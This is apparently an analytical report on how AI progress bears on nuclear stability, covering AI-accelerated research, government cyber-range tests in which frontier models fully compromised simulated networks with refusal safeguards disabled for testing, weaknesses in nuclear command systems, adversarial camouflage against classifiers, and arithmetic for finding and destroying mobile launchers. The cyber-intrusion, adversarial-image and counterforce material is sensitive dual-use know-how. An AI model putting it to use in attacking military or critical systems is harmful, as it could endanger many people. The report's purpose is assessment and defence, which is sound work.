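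METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

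Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, a small public trial, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure.

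Some strategists think that much faster research could eventually let one state carry out a disarming strike. METR's findings are about software, and a state would still have to build and test any new sensor or weapon.

### Network-attack tests from April to December 2026

The best public evidence on network attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a complete intrusion without harming anyone. In a range, the agent must combine dozens of steps across several machines, whereas shorter tests check one skill at a time.

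AISI's first major range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

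For the next range, Zero Energy, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a company network with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December.

| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
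|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
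| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the cyber range to last much longer.

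Several conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to carry out attacks, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. The first two conditions cannot by themselves explain the newer models' success, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and failed every time. The effect of the extra access is harder to judge.

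Repeated success on one network also provides limited evidence about others. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a low success rate on Zero Energy, but every run used the same machines with the same mistakes. Tests on more varied targets gave less dramatic results. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set the model challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

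AISI nevertheless considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The speed of change may matter more than the final score, because nuclear command equipment often stays in service for decades. AISI also measures a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, and in February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the November 2025 estimate was eight months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster February trend.

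### From company networks to nuclear command

Governments keep most details of NC3 secret, but some American equipment is known to have been very old. In *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a system coordinating nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. Officers have defended the old equipment as secure because it has no internet address for an attacker to reach.

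Isolating equipment from the internet makes an attack much harder, but attackers can still reach it through maintenance, new software or replacement parts. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection.

NC3 also has many ways to deliver the same order, including landlines, satellites, several kinds of radio and command aircraft that can themselves launch the silo missiles. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of blocking each of four routes, and the routes fail independently, the chance of blocking all four is only about 6 per cent. If all four depend on one flawed program, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent. The Pentagon's move towards internet-like networks, which Cortino and Murphy describe, could therefore weaken the system even if every new component is better protected than the one it replaces.

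The GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that Pentagon testers had found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team gained access to a system in an hour and full control within a day. The GAO did not name the systems, so this is only indirect evidence about NC3. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described a more direct case, in which a 1990s Pentagon review found that outsiders might have been able to enter a naval radio network that carried launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed how crews confirm orders as a result. US law now requires regular assessments of NC3's resistance to cyberattack, but the government does not publish the findings.

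A simulated company network is a poor proxy for such a system. Companies use common products that are documented and discussed at length in a language model's training text, which probably contains far less about custom military equipment with secret manuals. An agent in a cyber range can also fail and try again without consequences. An agent that succeeds in three of every ten attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and low costs make that many attempts affordable. On a military network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

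The goals also differ. An agent completes Zero Energy once it controls the network, whereas an attacker trying to prevent retaliation would have to stay hidden for months or years, then disable several kinds of communication at the chosen moment, with no chance to rehearse on the real system. To create a false warning of attack, an attacker would have to make satellites and radars give false readings that agree. Disrupting one sensor or delaying one message would be much easier and could still be dangerous in a crisis. The tests from April to December make limited disruption more plausible, but they are weak evidence that anyone could disable a nuclear arsenal.

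A government may fear an intrusion even if none has happened, because a search that finds nothing cannot prove that nothing is there. Let *p* be the probability of an intruder before the search and *d* the probability that the search would detect one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then:

*chance of an intruder after a clean search = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)*

Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an intruder is in their command system, and that a search would detect an intruder 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, their estimate falls to about 5 per cent. If news of stronger models raises their initial estimate to 50 per cent and halves the detection rate they expect to 40 per cent, the same search result leaves their estimate at about 38 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how published test results could make a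 government less confident in its command system without anyone attacking it.

Ordinary faults can raise the same suspicion. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour. Investigators later blamed a badly installed circuit card, but in a crisis the President might have had to act before they found the cause. A real intrusion could also be ambiguous, because a spy who only wants to read messages may need the same access as a saboteur.

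### Using the same models for defence

Defenders can use these models first, on systems they know better than any attacker does. In a two-week exercise, AISI had frontier models search a test copy of its research platform for configuration errors. The team found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used frontier models to scan the government's public code. The officials cautioned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix flaws in real systems. This caution applies as much to defence as to attack.

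Finding flaws is useful only if somebody repairs them. One test report that the GAO reviewed in 2018 showed that engineers had corrected just one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Programs can now repair some flaws automatically. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' automated systems searched millions of lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 68 per cent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them.

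Searching for flaws cannot show that none remain. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and prove mathematically that the program satisfies it for every input. A small, separate program called a proof checker confirms each step. Because the checker rejects faulty proofs from any source, engineers can rely on a proof without trusting the person or machine that wrote it.

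The obstacle to formally verifying software has been labour. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware), took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives an example in which the proofs show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proven properties are narrower than overall security, but proofs on this scale would previously have needed a large team of specialists.

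In a DARPA programme in the 2010s, engineers put seL4 and other verified code on an uncrewed helicopter called Little Bird. An attacking team that started with control of one part of the onboard computer could not reach the flight controls. NC3 needs similar separation, so that an intruder in a maintenance system or a reporting network cannot reach the equipment that carries launch orders.

This method may suit NC3 better than it suits most civilian systems. The most important NC3 messages are short and follow fixed formats, so engineers can specify exactly what a valid order looks like and what the receiving equipment must do with it. The government can also run models on its secret code inside a closed facility, while an opponent may never see that code. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find many of the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. The defender can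 search before the equipment enters service, but has to search again whenever a much stronger model appears.

Proofs cover only what the specification mentions. They do not stop an attacker who steals an officer's credentials or tampers with a chip before delivery, and a correct program can still pass on false data from a compromised sensor. Automatic repair is also risky in a system that must always deliver a valid order. A repair that closes a security flaw but occasionally rejects a genuine message would make unauthorised launch less likely and retaliation less certain. Engineers would have to test each change against both requirements before installing it, which could take much longer than finding the flaw because the equipment has to stay on alert.

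## Tests of software that finds military targets in satellite images

An attacker who cannot disable an opponent's command network could try to destroy the weapons instead. For mobile missiles, that requires finding the launchers. DOTA and DIOR-R have no category for missile launchers, but some public tests come closer by using real missile sites, military vehicles, or civilian vehicles imaged by radar from aircraft.

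### A search for missile sites in China

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri tested whether a neural network could speed up a search for air-defence sites, from which truck-mounted missiles shoot down aircraft. The search covered about 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area roughly the size of Jordan that contained 16 sites.

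The team had only 94 pictures of Chinese sites from outside the search area. It shifted, mirrored and rotated them to make almost 900,000 training examples, and started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. The network examined 19.7 million overlapping squares of satellite imagery, each 256 metres wide, and kept about 9,300 that it rated at least 99 per cent likely to contain a site. Another program grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate locations, which covered 0.15 per cent of the search area.

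Four people with no experience of satellite imagery then reviewed the candidates in 42 minutes on average. Three students with an average of 700 hours' experience had needed about 57 hours to search the same area by eye. Both groups scored about 90 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The 81-fold gain in speed excludes the computers' 13 hours of processing, which more processors would have shortened.

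The human review was essential because only 15 of the 2,079 candidates, or about one in 139, were real. The novices spent little more than a second on each candidate, yet none of them accepted more than one false site. The network detected the sixteenth site with a confidence of 99.999 per cent, but the grouping program, which discards isolated detections to reduce false alarms, removed it before anyone could review it. The software's detection rate is uncertain because finding 15 of 16 sites is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 70 per cent and almost 100 per cent.

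These sites were much easier to find than a moving launcher because they were up to 250 metres across, most had a distinctive arrangement of launch pads, and they would stay in place during the 13 hours of computing. The team identified them by their pads because the launchers are not always present or visible.

### Changes of angle and background

An Air Force program that looked for missiles rather than sites was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting a 90 per cent success rate. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data and not the algorithm (Tucker 2021, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The sensor and the number of missiles in view changed along with the viewing angle, so the test does not show how much the angle alone reduced accuracy.

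Later work on synthetic aperture radar separates these effects. In a radar image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots, mostly from metal corners and edges, with a dark shadow behind it. As the viewing angle changes, the spots move or vanish and the shadow gets longer or shorter.

The standard radar test, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s. It contains ten types of military vehicle, mostly recorded in the same grassy place, and modern networks identify about 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) investigated what networks rely on in both collections by training and testing them on whole images, on images with the vehicle blacked out, and on images with only the vehicle visible.

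| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Background removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network still identified the vehicle type in 73 per cent of MSTAR images after the vehicle was removed, because it had learned to recognise the ground around each type. This shortcut fails in new places. A network trained on two simple scenes in ATRNet-STAR scored 96.8 per cent on other images of those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent on three more cluttered ones. Removing the background raised the score to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images scored lower, at 16.8 per cent.

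The same shortcut could cause serious errors in nuclear targeting. Most peacetime pictures of launchers probably show them at bases, on parade or on exercise. A network trained on those pictures might partly learn to recognise fences and concrete, and miss the launchers once they disperse into forests.

Shaya also varied the radar's downward angle. Networks trained at one angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on images from that angle. Their average score fell to 58 per cent on images taken 15 degrees away from the training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees away and 26 per cent at 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help, although more images at every angle might.

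Gaps in the training collection reduced accuracy further. In one experiment, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, while the other ten had images only from 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those ten was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. The network misidentified almost 90 per cent of their images as one of the other 30 types. The software might therefore report an unfamiliar launcher as a familiar truck, with no sign of the error. Operators always know the radar's angle, so Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever the closest reference image was taken from a very different angle.

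The ATRNet-STAR images came from aircraft and had a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 metres. Liu and colleagues note that the main satellite radar collections are coarser than a metre, which makes vehicles hard to detect and classify in complex scenes. However, a launcher is bigger and more distinctive than a car, so in that respect finding one is easier than telling 40 civilian vehicles apart.

Maven, a Pentagon system that picks out targets in satellite and drone images, gives a rough idea of how such software performs outside the laboratory. Its accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are for objects in general, not launchers, and newer versions may be better.

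### The arithmetic of rare targets

Even a very accurate program can produce mostly false alarms if the target is rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100 million other vehicles. A program that never reported a launcher would still be 99.9999 per cent accurate. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) warns that training can push a program towards never reporting launchers, because developers have few pictures of launchers and many of everything else. They can correct for this by penalising missed launchers more heavily, but the program will then raise more false alarms.

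The number of false detections for each true one depends on four quantities:

*false detections per true one = (other vehicles × false-positive rate) / (launchers × detection rate)*

With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the program finds 90 launchers and wrongly flags 10,000 other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran give a similar ratio of false alarms to launchers found, about 100 to one, for the same false-positive rate. The table shows how these numbers change if the attacker narrows the search or looks twice.

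| Search | True detections | False detections | False per true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, one look | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| 10 million trucks, one look | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| All vehicles, two independent looks, both must agree | 81 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All vehicles, two looks, both must agree, a tenth of false alarms repeat | 81 | 1,000 | 12 |
| All vehicles, two independent looks, either is enough | 99 | 20,000 | 202 |

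Narrowing the search to trucks helps only if the software can reliably separate trucks from cars and all the launchers count as trucks. Looking twice also reduces false alarms, but how much it helps depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If the software mistakes one object in 10,000 for a launcher, two looks at 100 million objects would leave about one false alarm if the mistakes are independent, but about 1,000 if a tenth of them repeat. Some probably will repeat, because a crane or a timber lorry that resembles a launcher in the morning will probably resemble one in the afternoon. Using two different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar, should make the mistakes more independent, which is also why the United States wants both satellites and radars to confirm a missile attack.

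People can review the detections, so false ones need not all become targets. At the pace of the Missouri novices, one person could review 10,090 detections in about three and a half hours, and a team of twelve could do it in about 17 minutes. Judging a single vehicle would probably take longer than judging a missile site. Adding reviewers would not help if the image lacked the detail a person needs to tell a launcher from a truck.

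The required error rates are also hard to verify. To produce one false detection for each true one in a single scan of all the vehicles, the program would need a false-positive rate of about one in 1.1 million. To be 95 per cent confident of such a rate, testers would need to run the program on more than three million harmless vehicles without a false detection. Ordinary traffic could supply those examples, but testers have no comparable supply of launchers for measuring the detection rate, because launchers are few and their owners hide them.

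### Camouflage and covers

Camouflage lowers the detection rate. Air Force Times quotes the director of a Ukrainian drone company as saying that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

Training on AI-edited pictures of camouflaged vehicles can recover some of the loss. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used image-generating AI to add branches, nets or special coverings to copies of 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They trained a detector on the originals and the edited copies, then tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Its mean average precision was 20.1 points higher for foliage and 14.4 points higher for netting than that of a detector trained only on the originals.

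For multispectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, the gain was only 4.4 points, even after the team had adjusted the image generator using 14 real examples. General image generators were trained on many pictures of branches and nets but few of these coverings. An attacker could therefore expect the least help against the most specialised camouflage. The test pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles were easy to see, so the main difficulty was identifying the type of vehicle. Finding a hidden vehicle in a satellite image is a different and probably harder task.

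Another approach is to combine sensors, since it is difficult to hide from all of them at once. A camouflage net may match the colour of leaves but reflect near-infrared light differently, and a warm engine may show through it. Smooth manufactured surfaces also tend to polarise light (make its waves vibrate mainly in one direction) more than rough natural ones do. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, fitted a drone with cameras for all three effects. A separate network drew boxes around possible vehicles in each camera's image, and a final step compared the boxes and favoured places where they matched.

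A system using images from several sensors on a drone achieved a mean average precision of 82.7 per cent at a minimum overlap of 0.5. It was tested on 3,726 sets of images with five categories of camouflaged vehicle. The vehicles covered between 0.014 and 0.031 per cent of the image, or roughly 280 to 610 pixels in a two-megapixel picture. The result is good evidence that camouflage made for one sensor can fail against several. But a drone would have to enter the opponent's airspace, and heat cameras on commercial satellites capture far less detail.

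A solid cover can remove all the useful information from a satellite image. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists discovered a Chinese missile training area of 1,000 square kilometres where inflatable domes covered new silos under construction. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites. Kristensen's breakthrough came from a short video in Chinese state media, which a program searching only satellite images would have missed.

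### Patterns that fool a classifier

Ordinary camouflage makes a vehicle harder for people to see. An adversarial image contains changes designed to make a classifier fail, and a person may not notice them. Making one reverses the logic of training, because an adversary keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase the error. A simple version changes every pixel by the same small amount, *ε*:

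*new pixel = old pixel ± ε, choosing the sign that increases the error*

Many tiny changes to an image can together change how a classifier labels it. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a classifier labels it as either a launcher or a truck. The launcher score is 3 higher than the truck score, which gives a confidence of 95 per cent in "launcher". If each pixel affects the difference between the scores by an average of 0.05 per unit of brightness, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that favours "truck" moves the difference by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5. The truck score is then 2 higher, and the confidence in "launcher" falls to 12 per cent.

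An adversary may be able to fool a classifier without having access to it. Fetter and Sankaran report that altered images often fool networks other than the one used to make them, and even other kinds of machine learning models. A state could therefore build a substitute classifier, design a pattern that fools it and hope the pattern also fools the attacker's secret one. In some of the research behind this idea, however, the adversary could see how the real classifier labelled images, which a foreign government would be unlikely to see with a military system.

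The owner of a launcher cannot edit the opponent's satellite images, so it would have to paint or cover the vehicle with a pattern that still fools the software as the light, weather and viewing angle change. A 15-metre launcher covers only about 180 pixels at half-metre resolution, so fine detail would blur. Coarser patterns are more practical. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to edit images of vehicles so that they match nearby grass, trees or buildings but keep their shape. Its examples include overhead scenes, but editing a picture is easier than repainting a vehicle, and fooling radar would require physical changes to the surfaces that reflect it.

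Defences against adversarial images have a poor record. Adding altered images to the training data works against simple attacks, but Fetter and Sankaran report that multi-stage attacks still succeeded. They also cite a 2020 paper in which researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences by adapting the attack to each one. But nobody has found an alteration that fools every classifier, so the owner of a launcher could not be sure of fooling the software either.

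### Decoys and disguised launchers

Decoys have the best wartime record of any of these methods. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. According to Loss, aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers and special forces claimed around 20 more, but a later official survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things that resembled launchers. Some of the trucks looked the same as launchers in both infrared and radar, so it is not safe to assume that two sensors will make independent mistakes.

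Sensors and computers have improved greatly since the Scud hunt. Loss notes that this is partly why the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green consider the hunt a poor guide to modern searches. But better software can reject a decoy only if the sensor records some difference between the decoy and a launcher.

Decoys can also add false targets to the attacker's list. Suppose the owner of the 100 launchers adds 1,000 decoys, and the attacker's software and reviewers mistake 80 per cent of them for launchers. The list then contains 90 launchers and 800 decoys, about nine decoys per launcher, even if it includes no ordinary vehicles. A cheap inflatable might fool only a camera. A decoy that fooled several sensors would be more expensive, because it would also need the right heat and radar reflections, and perhaps wheel tracks and support vehicles.

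A state can disguise its launchers as something else instead of making other objects look like launchers. The Soviet Union disguised its missile trains as refrigerated freight trains. Disguising a road launcher as an ordinary lorry would lower the detection rate and stop the attacker from narrowing the search by ignoring lorries. The largest missiles are harder to disguise. Russia's Yars, an intercontinental missile more than 20 metres long, needs a vehicle with eight axles, while a shorter missile could fit inside a standard shipping container.

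Tests provide little direct evidence about whether disguise works. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), for example, merged civilian and military vehicles into one category, so its scores could not measure whether a program can tell a launcher from a lorry. Shaya's experiment with missing vehicle types is indirect evidence that disguise could work, because the network usually labelled those vehicles as types it had been trained on.

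### Deceptions saved for war

A program's speed and the share of an area it can rule out depend mostly on ordinary land and traffic, which an attacker can photograph in peacetime, so test results for both should carry over reasonably well to a real search. Results for the detection rate may not, because the opponent decides what its launchers look like.

Testers have started to use more realistic pictures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes collections of military vehicle images that include frames from videos of the war in Ukraine and footage from trials in France and Norway with bad weather, camouflage and small objects. These images are a clear improvement on tidy public photographs, but testers can only include deceptions they know about.

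An opponent has good reason to keep its best covers and decoys in storage until a war begins. It could also prepare the deception years earlier by corrupting the attacker's training data, a possibility Loss mentions. A state might do this without access to the attacker's computers. If its launchers always drove in peacetime with the same canopy or escort vehicles, the attacker's network might learn to look for those, and the state could then quickly remove them.

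Loss argues that only real use could validate the software, and real use would risk nuclear war. An attacker could learn something by asking a separate team to hide launchers from it, but that team would have to guess the opponent's methods. The opponent is also uncertain, because it cannot test its decoys on a secret classifier and may not know which sensors will be overhead. But its task is easier, because it needs to hide only some of its launchers, while an attacker trying to prevent retaliation has to find nearly all of them. Even without decoys, software that detected 90 per cent of the 100 launchers would miss ten.

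## Calculations of whether mobile missiles can be tracked and destroyed

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon and strike before it drives away. The attacker has to do this for nearly all the launchers at once, because any survivors could fire back. Nobody has tried this against a nuclear-armed state, so the evidence comes from calculations. They suggest that the danger is greatest for small countries, and that even there an attacker would need several things that better software cannot provide.

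### From detection to strike

A sensor can detect a launcher only if it is pointed at the right place in the right conditions. Satellite cameras can see the ground over land only about 30 per cent of the time because of darkness and cloud. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year. An attack on a whole force would therefore need radar as well.

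Machine learning helps most with identification, mainly by saving time. Suppose analysts need an hour to find a launcher in new images, and a missile then needs 20 minutes to arrive. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres per hour for those 80 minutes could be anywhere in a circle of about 14,000 square kilometres. If software finds it in one minute, the circle shrinks to about 960 square kilometres. On a single road, the stretch to cover shrinks from 133 kilometres to 35. Eliminating that last minute would shrink the circle by only another 9 per cent, because nearly all the remaining delay is the missile's flight time.

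Software can also help with tracking by matching sightings from different sensors and predicting which roads a launcher is likely to take. But it has to identify the launcher again after every interruption in tracking, and each interruption increases the number of vehicles that could be the launcher.

Passing on a launcher's location and striking it depend more on the weapons. US nuclear missiles cannot receive a new target location after launch, because planners fear that an opponent could block the message or divert the warhead. Ordinary ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into flight. Cruise missiles would take hours to reach launchers deep inside Russia or China. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that even an attacker with good tracking would need a very large number of warheads or a new kind of long-range missile.

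### How many launchers would survive

Let *p* be the chance that the attacker completes every step against one launcher, and *N* the number of launchers. If the attacker's failures are independent of each other:

*average number of survivors = N × (1 − p)*

*chance of destroying every launcher = pᴺ*

Suppose detection, tracking and striking each succeed 90 per cent of the time. The chance of all three succeeding is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so 27 of 100 launchers survive on average. Even with perfect detection, 19 would survive. Sending two warheads to each location might raise the success rate of the strike to 99 per cent, but about 20 launchers would still survive because the attacker would not know where they were.

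An attacker with an overall success rate of 95 per cent per launcher would leave five launchers on average, and would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.3 per cent per launcher, or 99.8 per cent for each of the three steps.

The defender can make it harder to destroy every launcher by building more of them. An Inside Science article on research by the political scientist Keir Lieber notes that leaders who feel vulnerable may stockpile more weapons and spread them over more places. With 200 launchers and the same 95 per cent success rate, ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would fall to about one in 28,500.

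In practice, failures would often not be independent. Launchers in the same brigade may use the same hiding places, and a broken data link could stop the attacker from striking any of them. The next table shows four cases in which the attacker destroys 95 of 100 launchers on average.

| How failures occur | Average survivors | Chance that none survive | Chance that 20 or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
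| Independently for each launcher | 5 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| In ten groups of ten, with each group hit or missed together | 5 | 60% | 9% |
| Mostly because of a new decoy, which has a 10% chance of working | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| All together, from a single fault | 5 | 95% | 5% |

In the decoy example, the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the launchers if the decoy fails and 59 per cent if it works. Correlated failures therefore make complete success much more likely, but also make disaster more likely. If the decoy works, about 41 launchers survive, and the attacker may not find out until those launchers fire.

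Even if the opponent has no decoys, the same arithmetic applies to an attacker that is unsure how good its own system is, such as a government that is 90 per cent sure its software works against the opponent's wartime camouflage.

### Accuracy, sensing and the case of North Korea

In 2017 Lieber and his colleague Daryl Press argued that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy because weapons were more accurate and sensors were better. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarises their results. A single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, but would have about a 90 per cent chance today.

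A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much:

*chance of destroying a silo = 1 − 0.5^((R / C)²)*

Here *R* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *C* is the distance from the silo within which half of all warheads land. If the two are equal, the chance of destroying the silo is 50 per cent. Halving *C* raises it to 94 per cent, before allowing for missiles that fail to work.

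Better accuracy also makes it easier to use two warheads on one silo. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that a warhead that exploded too far away to destroy the silo could still destroy or deflect the next one. Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads either hit or fail in flight, so a second can safely follow. Against 200 silos, two warheads each with a 9 per cent chance of success would leave about 166 intact, whereas two with a 90 per cent chance would leave about two. Accurate weapons can also be less powerful and explode high enough to avoid fallout, which might make an attack more tempting.

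These gains came from better navigation and guidance, and machine learning contributed little to them. They give states a good reason to put their missiles on vehicles, so the argument about sensing matters more here. Lieber and Press tested that argument on North Korea, which has a limited road network. Loss reports that, in their analysis, 20 radar satellites could observe at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones outside its airspace and four inside could watch about 97 per cent of the roads continuously.

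Fifty passes a day means one about every 29 minutes, and a launcher could drive 24 kilometres between passes. The drones would fill these gaps, but those inside North Korea's airspace would have to survive its air defences. A launcher's crew could also wait on one of the roads that are out of the drones' view. Loss's main objection is that Lieber and Press assume the attacker recognises every launcher its sensors observe, which is a large assumption given the results of the tests of recognition software.

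The number of targets has also grown. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) puts North Korea's force at more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and reports preparations to build more. Most of the new missiles will probably carry conventional warheads, but an attacker that could not tell which were nuclear would have to attack them all. If 3 per cent of 200 launchers were out of view and the attacker destroyed all the others, six would survive.

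Lieber told Inside Science that the North Koreans would have countermeasures to whatever technology the United States developed. As Ludvik points out, he and Press also acknowledge in a footnote that the North Korean result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Their calculation is good evidence that sensors could cover a small country much better than they did during the 1991 Scud hunt, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could destroy all the launchers there.

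### What radar satellites could cover

Drones cannot safely patrol the interior of Russia or China, so an attacker would have to rely heavily on satellites. A satellite radar has two modes, one that makes detailed images of stationary objects and one that searches a wider area for moving ones. The second mode looks for small shifts in the frequency of the echo, which depend on a vehicle's speed. This is hard from orbit because the ground is moving at about 24,000 kilometres per hour relative to the satellite. This mode also loses a launcher whenever it stops, so the attacker has to switch between the two.

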